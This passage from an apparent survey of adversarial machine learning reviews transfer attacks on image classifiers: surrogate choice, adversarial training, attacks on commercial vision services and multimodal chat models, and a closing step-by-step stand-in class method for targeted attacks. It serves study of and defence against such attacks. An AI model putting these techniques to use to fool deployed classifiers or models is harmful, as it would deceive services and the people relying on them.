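| $\varepsilon$ | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Transfer rate, best single surrogate | 35% | 53% | 0.2% |
| Transfer rate, ensemble | 62.8% | 63.6% | 3.4% |
| Two score-based query attacks | 77.5% and 91.3% | 92.9% and 98.8% | 95.4% and 100% |

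The ensemble's transfer rate fell from 63.6% on CIFAR-10 to 3.4% on ImageNet, although the perturbation budget was the same, about 13 of 255 steps. The least likely of 1,000 classes is probably much further away than the least likely of ten. The best single surrogate had a transfer rate of 0.2% on ImageNet, which is one success in 500 attempts (five runs on 100 photographs).

The ensemble's 3.4% is also far below the 11% to 46% that Liu and colleagues obtained. The smaller budget probably explains much of the difference, since the root mean square of their changes was more than twice what $\varepsilon = 0.05$ permits. The low rate for a single surrogate agrees better with Inkawhich and colleagues' 0.3% to 0.6%.

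Two advantages help explain the query-based attacks' large apparent lead over the transfer attack on ImageNet. They saw the target's scores, while the transfer attack needed only a label to confirm each success. They also used an average of 18,797 or 44,354 queries for each adversarial example they found. (The paper gives a limit of 10,000 queries per photograph, which doesn't fit these averages.) The transfer attack sent one query per photograph, so at a 3.4% success rate it needed about 29 queries per success, which is few for an attacker who can use any photograph that works.

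Suya and colleagues also tested whether they could improve the surrogates by training them further on images produced during the query-based attacks, labelled with the target's outputs. On MNIST, the transfer rate rose from 60.6% to 64.4% with images from one attack and to 77.9% with images from the other. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 65.6% to 8.6% and 33.4%. They suspect that the images were too similar to the few photographs they came from, a lack of variety that also limits Jacobian-based augmentation. They did not try the further training on ImageNet because it would have required too many resources.

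### Targets trained on adversarial examples

All the targets so far were ordinary networks. An owner who expects attacks can use adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. For each training image, the inner part looks for the allowed change that hurts the network most. The outer part then adjusts the parameters so that even this change does little harm. Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner search. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, white-box PGD cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 92.7% to 0.8%. The same network trained on PGD examples started lower, at 79.4%, but kept 43.7%.

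PGD needs several gradient computations for every training image, so early attempts at adversarial training on ImageNet used a single step instead. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a network trained this way can lower its training loss either by becoming hard to fool or by bending its loss surface near each image so that a single gradient step points in a useless direction. Papernot and colleagues had described the second effect, which is called gradient masking.

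An Inception v3 network trained this way misclassified 22% of unaltered photographs. The error rate rose to 26.6% when the attacker altered the photographs using the network's own gradient, and to 36.3% when the attacker used an ordinary Inception v4 as a surrogate, so the attacker with full access added fewer errors than the one with a surrogate. When the attacker with full access took a small random step before computing the gradient, the error rate rose to 64.8%.

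Ensemble adversarial training avoids this problem by taking some of the training examples from other, fixed networks, so the network being trained cannot weaken those examples by distorting its own gradient. Tramèr and colleagues tested this with 20 untargeted transfer attacks from networks not used in training, at $\varepsilon = 16/256$. The table gives the target's error rate under the worst of the 20.

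| Training of the target | Inception v3, unaltered | Inception v3, worst attack | Inception-ResNet v2, unaltered | Inception-ResNet v2, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 51.2% | 19.6% | 44.4% |
| Single-step adversarial | 22.0% | 40.8% | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Ensemble adversarial | 23.6% | 34.0% | 20.2% | 27.0% |

For Inception-ResNet v2, the most damaging attack raised the ordinary network's error rate by 24.8 percentage points and raised the error rate of the network trained on an ensemble by 6.8. Attacking all three outside surrogates together was no more effective than attacking them one at a time. Training on an ensemble was meant to defend against transfer, and multi-step white-box attacks still broke it.

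Average accuracy could be misleading in the 2017 competition. The winning defence in the final round averaged 95.3%, but was only 11.8% accurate against some of the attacks. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, was a version of Tramèr and colleagues' network that randomly altered each image before classifying it.

Later defences hold up much better. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 untargeted black-box attacks on two ResNet-50 networks, one ordinary and one with standard adversarial training, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs and $\varepsilon = 4/255$. The nine pure transfer attacks used an ordinary Wide ResNet as the surrogate. One of the strongest, LGV, gathers many versions of the surrogate by training it further. It fooled the ordinary target 90.11% of the time and the robust one 2.92% of the time, and no other transfer attack beat it on the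 robust target. With $\varepsilon$ raised to 16/255, all nine still fooled the robust target less than 20% of the time.

Query-based attacks also had low success rates against robust models. Square, which uses scores, fooled the robust ResNet-50 16.05% of the time, and SignFlip, which uses only labels, fooled it 4.29% of the time. On Swin-L, a much larger robust network, the rates fell to 8.65% for Square and 1.65% for SignFlip, while no pure transfer attack exceeded 1.14%. Switching from transfer to queries therefore brought only a small gain in this test for an attacker who sees only labels, because most of the difficulty came from how the target was trained.

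### Robust models as surrogates

An attacker can download robust models too. When Suya and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 model with three ordinary surrogates, only 10.1% of the untargeted examples succeeded. With two robust surrogates, a DenseNet and a ResNet, the rate rose to 40.7%. But using the robust surrogates against the ordinary target reduced the targeted success rate from 63.6% to 18.4%. Suya and colleagues think the two kinds of network have different weaknesses because ordinary networks rely on noisy features that small changes can disturb, while robust networks rely on more meaningful ones.

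Two studies from 2025 repeated the comparison with many more networks. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* averages the results of nine untargeted attacks over more than 160 targets. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 network designs adversarially and compared them with ordinary versions of the same designs. They used four small designs as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. Their attack adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph.

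The table combines these results. The row for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ gives Suya and colleagues' success rates. The rows for 8/255 and 4/255, from the transparency study, give the percentage points that the attacks added to the targets' error rates when the surrogate was a robust model of medium strength. The row for 16/255 gives the error rates from Awad and colleagues' experiment, which include photographs that the targets would have misclassified anyway. Figures can therefore be compared only within a row and for the same kind of target.

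| Dataset and $\varepsilon$ | Ordinary target, ordinary surrogate | Ordinary target, robust surrogate | Robust target, ordinary surrogate | Robust target, robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.05 | 63.6 | 18.4 | 10.1 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.4 | 20.9 | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 33.2 | 8.2 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | 67.1 | 73.4 | 51.9 | 86.8 |

Robust surrogates did better against robust targets in every row. Djilani and colleagues found the same at 4/255, with an average gain of 6.42 percentage points. Their best result against Swin-L was 12.55%, up from 1.26%, using a hybrid attack that also queried the target. They also found that the gradients of robust targets aligned better with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the models' designs were very different.

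The results for ordinary targets conflict. Djilani and colleagues found that robust surrogates lowered the success rate on an ordinary ResNet-50 by about 35 percentage points, which agrees with the transparency study. But Awad and colleagues found that robust surrogates were slightly better against ordinary targets as well.

The most likely reason is their perturbation budget, which was four times as large. To fool a robust surrogate, an attack has to change features that are hard to disturb, and other networks may rely on those features too. A budget of 4/255 may be too small to change them enough to fool those networks, while 16/255 can be enough. Wang and colleagues provide some support for this. Under the permissive conditions common in transfer research, they ran plain PGD on a robust Swin-B and fooled four targets 78.5% of the time on average. They warn that a high success rate can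 come from the choice of surrogate alone, rather than from a better attack. Testers can also underestimate transfer if they leave on the random resizing that Jiang and Chen found to weaken attacks from robust surrogates.

Some of the 86.8% in Awad and colleagues' experiment may be mistakes the robust targets would have made anyway, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy. But this can't explain the gap between 51.9% and 86.8%, since both figures are for the same targets.

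Djilani and colleagues tested a defence that combines a robust network with an ordinary one. It ranks second on a public leaderboard for white-box attacks, but it did worse against several black-box attacks than networks with plain adversarial training. This is probably because the ordinary surrogates had the same weaknesses as the defence's ordinary network.

### Choosing a surrogate without knowing the target

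At small budgets, an attacker should match the surrogate to the target, but the owner of a private classifier doesn't have to reveal how they trained it. Combining both kinds of surrogate did not solve this problem for Suya and colleagues, who tried all 31 combinations of their three ordinary and two robust CIFAR-10 surrogates and found none that worked well on both targets. All five together succeeded 63.5% of the time on the ordinary target and 9.5% on the robust one, almost the same as the three ordinary surrogates alone. The researchers suspect the attack concentrates on the ordinary networks because those are easier to fool.

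If the attacker has to guess, the best choice depends on how likely the target is to be robust. The transparency study has the figures for VNI-FGSM, one of the stronger attacks, on ImageNet at 4/255. An ordinary surrogate added 33.9 percentage points to an ordinary target's errors and 1.7 to a robust target's. A robust surrogate added 10.6 and 8.1. If $p$ is the probability that the target is ordinary, the ordinary surrogate is better when

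$$33.9p + 1.7(1-p) > 10.6p + 8.1(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is above about 0.22. So an attacker should use a robust surrogate only if fairly confident that the target is robust too.

The same study treats the choice between a robust and an ordinary model as a game between attacker and defender, and finds that secrecy does little to protect a defender who plays well. For the nine attacks on ImageNet, revealing whether the target was robust raised its error rate by at most 0.64 percentage points. The effect is small because a sensible defender would nearly always use a robust model, and a sensible attacker would assume so. Secrecy helps much more if the attacker wrongly expects an ordinary model.

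Not knowing how the target was trained is mostly a problem for an attacker with a single attempt, because one with hard-label access can test the target. Suya and colleagues suggest trying several sets of surrogates on the first few images and keeping the set that works best. On the average figures above, VNI-FGSM with an ordinary surrogate fools an ordinary target on about 45% of the photographs it originally classified correctly, but a robust target on only about 2%. If ten such examples all fail, the target is probably robust, since an ordinary one would resist all ten only about 0.3% of the time. Individual targets differ from the average, so the real test would be less clear-cut, but it should not take many queries.

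Attackers can also compensate for a poorly matched surrogate by choosing which images to attack first. Suya and colleagues ranked 1,000 images, mainly by how few PGD steps each needed to fool the surrogates, and tried the easiest first. Against the robust CIFAR-10 model, attacks using ordinary surrogates took an average of 20.4 queries to find ten successful examples in this order, compared with 100.8 in random order. Attacks using robust surrogates took 26 in random order.

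On ImageNet, even an attacker who has correctly identified a robust target has no good transfer attack when perturbations must be small. At a limit of 4/255, none of the nine attacks in the transparency study raised the robust targets' average error rate by more than 8.2 percentage points with any surrogate tested.

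## What happened when transfer attacks were sent to commercial services?

Nearly all the targets described so far were networks the researchers ran themselves. The main exceptions were the digit classifiers companies trained for Papernot and colleagues in 2016 and the Clarifai service that Liu and colleagues attacked. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested commercial services on a much larger scale. On average, the services misclassified 6% to 23% of the altered photographs of objects, but an unknown share of those errors would have happened without any attack.

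### Four services and 36,000 altered images

Mao and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. They tested two tasks, recognising objects in photographs from ten ImageNet classes and telling men from women in photographs of faces. Google's service did not offer gender classification.

The researchers trained their surrogates on about 5,000 photographs of objects or 10,000 of faces, without using any answers from the services. The same attack would therefore work, or fail, against a service that returns a single label or one that the attacker can't query at all. They varied four things:

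- **Network:** ResNets with 18, 34 or 50 layers, plus VGG-16 and Inception v3.
- **Starting point:** either random weights or a network already trained on all of ImageNet.
- **Training data:** the plain images, the same images with random rotations and colour changes, or the plain images plus adversarial examples.
- **Attack:** nine white-box methods, including FGSM, PGD and C&W.

The ResNets account for 3 × 2 × 3 × 9 = 162 combinations, and the other two networks bring the total to 180. The researchers used each combination to alter the same 200 images, producing 36,000 adversarial examples per task. The perturbation budget was $\varepsilon = 0.1$, or about 25 of 255 brightness steps. The researchers could see mild noise in the images at this size and described the experiments as a stress test.

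### Deciding when a service is wrong

A laboratory classifier picks one class from a list that the attacker also has, whereas the commercial services return several labels from their own vocabularies, each with a confidence score. For one photograph of a baseball, AWS Rekognition returned "Sports" at 91.7%, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%. All three are correct, but a test that compared only the top label with "baseball" would count this result as an error.

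To deal with this, Mao and colleagues first read the labels that each service returned for the original photographs in each class and picked out by hand those that fitted the class. The slides for *Transfer Attacks Revisited* list "Motor", "Car" and "Van" among the labels accepted for "engine". They then ignored every label below a confidence threshold, which was 50% for Google and AWS but 10% for Baidu and Aliyun, because those two give many of their labels low scores. They chose the thresholds to remove as many weak labels as possible without losing much accuracy on the original photographs.

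Let $M_c$ be the labels accepted for class $c$, and $R(x^*)$ the labels above the threshold for an altered photograph $x^*$. If the true class is $c$ and the surrogate assigns the altered photograph to a wrong class $t$, the photograph is

$$\text{misclassified if } R(x^*) \cap M_c = \varnothing, \qquad \text{matched if } R(x^*) \cap M_t \neq \varnothing.$$

The misclassification rate measures untargeted success, and the matching rate is a rough measure of targeted success. If the service lists both the true class and the target class for a photograph, the photograph counts as matched but not as misclassified.

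The results depend on the hand-made lists of acceptable labels. A list that leaves out an acceptable label makes the misclassification rate too high. A list that is too broad makes the matching rate too high and the misclassification rate too low, because an untargeted attack has to remove every label on the list to succeed. Some of the lists do seem broad, for example in grouping cars with engines.

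### The average rates

The table gives the averages over the 162 ResNet combinations, which is what an attacker would get by choosing a combination at random.

| Service | Objects misclassified | Objects matched | Women labelled as men | Men labelled as women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | not offered | not offered |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
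| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 4.9% |

No service had the lowest rate in every column. It was easy to make Baidu produce an error but hard to make it produce the same error as the surrogate, while Aliyun showed the opposite pattern. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these figures, which depend on the ten classes and the lists.

On Aliyun, more photographs were matched than misclassified, so at least 3.3% of the altered photographs, or a third of all matches, received a label for the wrong class but also kept one for the right class. An attacker who needs the correct label to disappear would not count these as successes.

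Mao and colleagues argue that these matching rates contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that targeted examples almost never transfer. But Mao and colleagues set a much easier goal. They accepted whichever of the other nine classes the surrogate gave, while Liu and colleagues chose an unrelated wrong class in advance from 1,000. Some photographs may also have matched before anyone altered them. In one example from the slides, a service correctly returned both "cat" and "computer keyboard" for a single photograph.

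### Results that differed from laboratory work

To separate the effects of the attacker's choices, Mao and colleagues fitted a linear regression in which each choice adds or subtracts a fixed number of percentage points:

$$\text{rate} \approx a_{\text{service}} + b_{\text{attack}} + c_{\text{training}} + d_{\text{depth}}.$$

For misclassified objects, the service alone explained 64.5% of the variation between combinations. Adding how the surrogate was trained raised this to only 65.6%, but adding the attack raised it to 89.9%. Adding the ResNet's depth made no measurable difference.

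Single-step attacks worked best. FGSM's misclassification rate was 7 percentage points higher than PGD's and 12 higher than C&W's, although PGD and C&W are stronger when the attacker has the target's parameters. FGSM also did best on faces. Mao and colleagues suggest that the gradient at the original image is the information most likely to transfer, and that attacks transfer less when they use more information about the surrogate. Su and colleagues had already found the same ranking on ImageNet networks, but Juuti and colleagues had found that several small steps transferred much better than one on digits.

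FGSM may also do well because it changes the image more than PGD, where some steps cancel out, and C&W, which keeps its changes small. Across the attacks, the $L_2$ norm of the change correlated with the misclassification rate at more than 0.8. The correlation for the $L_\infty$ norm was at most 0.41, and it almost vanished once the researchers controlled for the $L_2$ norm.

They also found that no surrogate architecture was consistently best, whereas Su and colleagues had found that examples from VGG networks transferred unusually well. Their own figures are less clear, because a separate regression on four VGG networks implies that VGG-16's examples had an average misclassification rate of about 22%, compared with about 13% for pretrained ResNets with plain training data. That looks more like Su and colleagues' result.

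The surrogate's depth had no consistent effect. On objects, the three ResNets did equally well, and on faces the shallowest did slightly better. VGG-16 beat VGG-11, VGG-13 and VGG-19 by about 8 points, and Mao and colleagues conclude from this that a moderate depth works best. But VGG-13 and VGG-19 did no better than VGG-11, and the comparison used only one training method for each depth, so the advantage may be specific to VGG-16.

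This doesn't refute Demontis and colleagues' advice to use simple surrogates, because they measured simplicity by how smooth the loss is, not by how many layers the network has. Their small networks would also have been little use here, since one with two layers was only about 15% accurate on the ten object classes.

Pretraining made the surrogates about 5% more accurate. On objects, it lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 points but raised the matching rate by 2.0. On faces, it raised both rates, by 1.9 and 1.3 points respectively. Mao and colleagues argue that if pretraining simply made the surrogate more similar to the target, both rates for objects should have risen, so "similarity" can't be a single quantity. The effects are small, though, and the higher matching rate may have a simpler explanation. When an accurate surrogate makes a mistake, its wrong label may be more likely to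 name something the photograph really resembles or contains, which the service might list anyway.

### Errors on unaltered photographs

The rates include errors that the services would have made on the original photographs. Mao and colleagues divided the number of misclassified examples by the number sent. They plotted each service's accuracy on unaltered photographs at different thresholds but did not use it to correct the rates.

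Mao and colleagues describe the transferability of C&W's examples as trivial. Yet a rough estimate from the regression coefficients is that Google misclassified about 18% of these examples, Baidu 14%, and AWS and Aliyun 2% each. If C&W's small changes have almost no effect, most of the average error on Google and Baidu was there before the attack.

One problem with this explanation is that the researchers say the four services had similar accuracy on unaltered photographs. If so, Google and Baidu must have been sensitive to even very small changes. The regression also assumes that switching attacks has the same effect on every service, which can only be approximately true.

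Comparisons between attacks on the same service are safer. Every attack started from the same 200 photographs, so FGSM's 12-point lead over C&W must come from the changes to the images. The missing correction does affect the paper's finding that photographs the surrogate already misclassifies make better adversarial examples, because those photographs are probably hard for the services too.

### Random patterns

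To test whether the $L_2$ norm matters by itself, Mao and colleagues made adversarial examples without using gradients. They randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1, checked whether the result fooled the surrogate, and tried again if it did not, up to 1,000 times per photograph. The table compares these random examples with the ordinary attacks. The FGSM column is calculated from the regression coefficients for the ResNets.

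| Service | Average of all attacks | FGSM | Random patterns that fooled the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | about 30% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | about 26% | 36.7% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | about 14% | 25.4% |
| AWS | 7.1% | about 14% | 16.5% |

The random patterns did better than FGSM on every service, although FGSM uses the gradient and both used the same $\varepsilon$. Mao and colleagues take this as evidence that a large $L_2$ norm makes examples transfer. But noise can confuse two models that share no particular weakness, as Wang and colleagues' objection to large budgets implies.

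Testing the patterns on the surrogate first probably did little to find ones that also fool the target. If both models were linear, a random pattern's effect on each model's score would follow a bell curve, and the correlation between the two effects would equal the cosine between the models' gradients. The best of 1,000 patterns would typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average on the surrogate. With a cosine of 0.04, the highest average that Liu and colleagues measured between ImageNet networks, the same pattern would be only $3.2 \times 0.04 \approx 0.13$ standard deviations above average on the target, which is hardly better than a pattern chosen at random.

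The test on the surrogate may have selected fragile photographs instead. If the researchers left out photographs for which no pattern worked, the remaining ones would be those whose labels change most easily when noise is added. The obvious control is to send random patterns that nobody has tested on a surrogate. Juuti and colleagues did this with digits, but Mao and colleagues report no such result for the services.

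Other researchers had shown that noise alone can fool these services. In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) set randomly chosen pixel values to the minimum or maximum. They increased the share of changed values until Google's labels were completely different from those for the original image. On 100 ImageNet photographs, this required changing 14.25% of the values on average, and 35% was always enough. When they applied a noise filter to the noisy images before submitting them, Google returned mostly the original labels. This noise was much stronger than the ±0.1 patterns, with a root mean square of at least 48 brightness steps compared with about 25.

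*Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (Goodman and Wei, 2019) later succeeded with a weaker version of the same noise, applied to between 1% and 4% of the values in 100 photographs of cats. At 4%, the overall change is about as large as that of the ±0.1 patterns, or somewhat larger. The Google, Microsoft and Clarifai services mislabelled nearly all of the images, while Amazon's still labelled more than half correctly.

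Goodman and Wei counted any top label other than "cat" as an error, which is stricter than Mao and colleagues' lists. They also did not subtract the errors each service made without added noise. This matters most for Microsoft's service, which had mislabelled 42 of the 100 cats, while the other services had mislabelled between one and three.

AWS was the hardest service to fool, both with Mao and colleagues' random patterns and with Goodman and Wei's noise. This fits the idea that much of the untargeted success came from sensitivity to noise, but the published rates don't show how much. The matching rates are better evidence of transfer, because noise is less likely to cause the same mistake the surrogate made. FGSM's matching rate was about 5 points higher than C&W's, so some transfer took place, but not much.

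### A poor attack, but a cheap one

Mao and colleagues state that transfer attacks perform poorly on average, but they tell the services to take the threat seriously because even an inexperienced attacker can succeed more than 20% of the time at very little cost. A spammer who has many pictures and doesn't mind which one gets past a filter would have to send Google about four for each success, and Aliyun about 16. Someone who needs one particular photograph to get through would usually fail, even on Google.

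The spammer also has no reason to care whether an error comes from transfer, noise or a mistake the service would have made anyway, but the defender does, because a noise filter might remove much of the problem if noise causes most of the errors. If random noise works as well as FGSM, nobody needs to train a surrogate.

The study tested every combination of surrogate and attack on the same 200 photographs, with only ten classes and 20 photographs in each. Its average rates have standard errors of less than half a percentage point, but these measure the variation between combinations, not how much the rates would change with different photographs. The attacks were already several years old, and the researchers ran each with only one group of settings, such as ten steps for PGD.

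The services may also have changed since these tests, so a rate measured one year may not apply to the service sold under the same name the next. *Requirements of API Documentation* (2020) cites earlier work by its authors showing that vision services change over time without adequate notice to developers.

### Cloud tests from 2025 and 2026

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) reports accuracy on unaltered photographs, which the 2022 study left out. The table shows how often four services still classified photographs correctly at $\varepsilon = 16/255$. MI-FGSM is a 2018 attack that takes repeated steps, each keeping some of the direction of earlier ones.

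| Service | Unaltered | After MI-FGSM | After the paper's new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 81.3% | 44.8% | 15.7% |
| Tencent | 47.0% | 24.7% | 13.9% |
| Baidu | 48.5% | 29.7% | 10.9% |
| Huawei | 64.3% | 25.0% | 21.7% |
| Average | 60.3% | 31.1% | 15.6% |

MI-FGSM would have an average success rate of 69% if counted in the 2022 way, but the services already got 40% of the photographs wrong before the attack. Assuming that the changes never corrected a mistake, MI-FGSM caused errors on about 48% of the photographs that the services had originally classified correctly, and the new attack did so on about 74%. MI-FGSM's 48% may be too high, because its result on Huawei looks odd. It reduced Huawei's accuracy to 25%, while two closely related attacks left it at 49% to 50%. With a similar figure for Huawei, the services' average accuracy under MI-FGSM would be about 37% instead of 31.1%.

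The services did far worse in this test than Aliyun did in 2022, when its error rate on altered photographs was 6.4%, although the new test had a smaller perturbation budget. Better attacks are probably part of the reason, since the new attack did much better than MI-FGSM on most of the services. Scoring is probably another, because the 2022 test had only ten classes and broad lists of acceptable labels. In the new test, Aliyun failed on 18.7% of the unaltered photographs, nearly three times its 2022 error rate on altered ones.

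Other recent tests also report high untargeted success rates, but they are small. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) used 50 photographs that the services had classified correctly. Three attacks made on a transformer succeeded 76% to 86% of the time on Baidu and 74% to 80% on Aliyun. With only 50 photographs, a measured rate of 80% is consistent with a true rate between about 67% and 89%. Forcing a particular label is still harder. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) sent 100 targeted examples to Google Cloud Vision and describes the service as much more difficult to transfer to than the other models in the study.

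Researchers still don't agree on what counts as success:

- *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) gives two rates for 60 photographs sent to Baidu, whose service has more than 100,000 categories. One counts a success when the correct class is not the top label, and the other only when it is missing from the top five.
- *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) asked models that take both images and text for a one-word label, and counted a success whenever the word differed from the one for the original image. This avoids counting old errors as successes, but a change from "dog" to "puppy" would count.
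- *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) first put yes-or-no questions to three commercial models and counted "No" as a success. It then added open-ended questions, in case the attack worked only when the choice of answers was so narrow, and found that it still worked.

Models that answer questions about images have become the main commercial targets. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, MI-FGSM lowered the average accuracy of five such models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic only slightly, from 79.2% to 74.7%. The paper's new attack lowered it to 47.5%. Both attacks used three ordinary ImageNet classifiers as surrogates.

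A better choice of surrogate made even plain PGD effective. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran it on several public CLIP models, which learn to give an image and its description similar internal representations. They altered photographs of ten celebrities so that CLIP would represent each celebrity like another of the ten, giving 90 pairs. The budget was 8/255, less than a third of Mao and colleagues'. The table shows how often four commercial models named the person the attacker chose, and how often they failed to name the person actually shown.

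| Model | Named the chosen person | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |

Noise might stop a model from recognising one celebrity, but it would almost never make the model name the other celebrity the attacker had chosen. The first column is therefore much stronger evidence of transfer than any of the untargeted rates from 2022. Zhang and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds, since an attacker could try several versions of an image in private and publish the one that works. They also see their results as an example of a threat that was long dismissed as impractical but now matters because people use the technology differently, for example by asking a chatbot whether a news photograph is real.

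## Which assumptions made transfer look easier than it is?

In most laboratory tests of transfer, the surrogate and the target learned from the same images and sorted them into the same classes. The two networks often had similar designs, and nobody had hardened the target. An outsider attacking a private classifier may have none of these advantages. When researchers removed them, transfer usually weakened, though by widely varying amounts. But some tests also put attackers at a disadvantage by stopping their attacks too early.

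### Shared training data

Suya and colleagues, in their survey of 164 black-box attacks, grade the attacker's data by how much it overlaps with the target's training data. Overlap is complete when the attacker has the target's own training images, or others from the same source with the same classes. It is partial when some of the images or classes match, for example because the target's owner mixed public photographs with private ones. There is no overlap when neither matches, and this case is closest to a commercial service with secret training data. On a second scale, they separate attackers with enough data to train a decent model from those with only a handful of examples. They grade a downloaded model by the data its makers used.

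Most attacks without queries assume complete overlap between the attacker's data and the target's. In the survey's table, 71 works fall under complete overlap and 14 under no overlap, with two in both. The table lists no attack, with or without queries, for someone with plenty of data that matches the target's only partly or not at all. Yet Suya and colleagues think this may be the most relevant case in practice. Anyone can collect many roughly similar images from the internet, but few people can get a company's private data. Someone attacking a medical image classifier, for instance, might have only ImageNet.

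*On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) measures how much it helps an attack when the surrogate shares data and classes with the target. It lists 18 earlier transfer attacks, nearly all of which had been tested on targets that shared both. Papernot and colleagues' method was one of the few that did not share the target's data, although its substitutes still used the target's classes.

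For their own test, Jalwana and colleagues downloaded about two million photographs from Flickr, Google and similar services. They cleaned a small subset by hand and trained surrogates on about 1,000 photographs per class. They then trained a generator, a network that turns random noise into patterns meant to mislead the surrogates on any photograph. They tried these patterns on ordinary ImageNet networks, and the table shows how many percentage points of accuracy those networks lost. In the last column, the surrogates were also ImageNet networks.

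| Surrogates | Separate data, 2 classes | Separate data, 14 classes | Separate data, about 25 classes | Same data, same 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, DenseNet, one ResNet | 33.6 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet, DenseNet, two VGGs | not tested | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet, DenseNet, two ResNets | not tested | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

With about 25 classes, using separate data weakened the attack by 4 to 14 points, but it still did a lot of damage. In the first row, going from two classes to about 25 gained 20 points, and full knowledge added only 4 more. Training a surrogate to tell many things apart may therefore matter more than training it on the target's own photographs.

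Other conditions in the experiment still favored transfer. The targets were a ResNet, a VGG and a MobileNet, so most surrogate groups included models closely related to at least two of them. The researchers also trained and tested the patterns on only six classes.

### Shared classes

Commercial services use their own labels, which makes it hard to decide when an attack has succeeded. The difference in classes can also make the attack fail. If a surrogate has separate classes for two similar dog breeds, the easiest change for PGD may be to push a photograph from one breed to the other. That may not change the label returned by a target that has a single class for dogs.

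*Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) studied an attacker who can't query the target and doesn't know its exact classes. In one example, a patient who wants drugs tries to fool a hospital system that detects pain from facial expressions. The patient could collect photographs of faces, but would have to guess the hospital's categories because medical definitions of pain differ.

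The surrogate and the target had the same architecture and the same amount of training data, but the share of classes and images they had in common varied. The attacks used up to 1,000 steps of PGD at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The table shows how the resulting fall in the target's accuracy correlated with each kind of overlap. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothes, and Mini-ImageNet contains 84-by-84-pixel photographs in 100 classes.

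| Dataset | Correlation with shared classes | Correlation with shared images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Richards and colleagues emphasise that the correlations change sign from one dataset to another, so an attacker can't assume that more overlap means more success. Some of these changes may be noise. On CIFAR-100, they tested only 25 combinations of class and image overlap, and chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.3 in either direction with so few points. The strong correlations between shared images and success on the two datasets with 100 classes are more convincing. Results also varied more between repeated runs when the models had few classes in common, which is a problem for an attacker with only one attempt.

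Masked PGD, the proposed remedy, hides a random selection of the surrogate's class outputs, computes a PGD step, and repeats this with 100 different selections before averaging the results. This keeps the attack from depending on any one class that the target might lack. With masked PGD, the number of shared classes had almost no effect on success, which rose steadily with the proportion of images in common. Each step requires about 100 times as many gradient computations.

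Richards and colleagues suggest that an attacker can estimate a lower bound on success by running masked PGD against a practice target that shares few classes and no images with the surrogate. But the estimate is a lower bound only for targets similar to the practice one. In their experiments, both models had the same architecture and were trained on images from the same dataset, even when they had no images in common. A hospital's photographs could differ from the attacker's in lighting, camera and patients.

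They also found that when both models were adversarially trained, the target was in most cases less accurate under attack than an ordinary target facing an ordinary surrogate, by up to 5.9 percentage points. The gap grew as the models shared fewer classes. This doesn't show that adversarially training the target alone would make it less accurate under attack, because the surrogate changed too, and robust surrogates are better at fooling robust targets.

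### A chosen class that the surrogate doesn't know

A targeted attack seems impossible if the surrogate has no output for the class the attacker wants. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer...?*, got around this with a stand-in class:

1. Send the target ordinary photographs from each of the surrogate's classes and record the labels.
2. Find a surrogate class that the target often labels as the chosen class. A target that knows snakes but not lizards, for example, tends to label lizards as snakes.
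3. Alter the photograph so that the surrogate sees a lizard, and hope that the target sees a snake.

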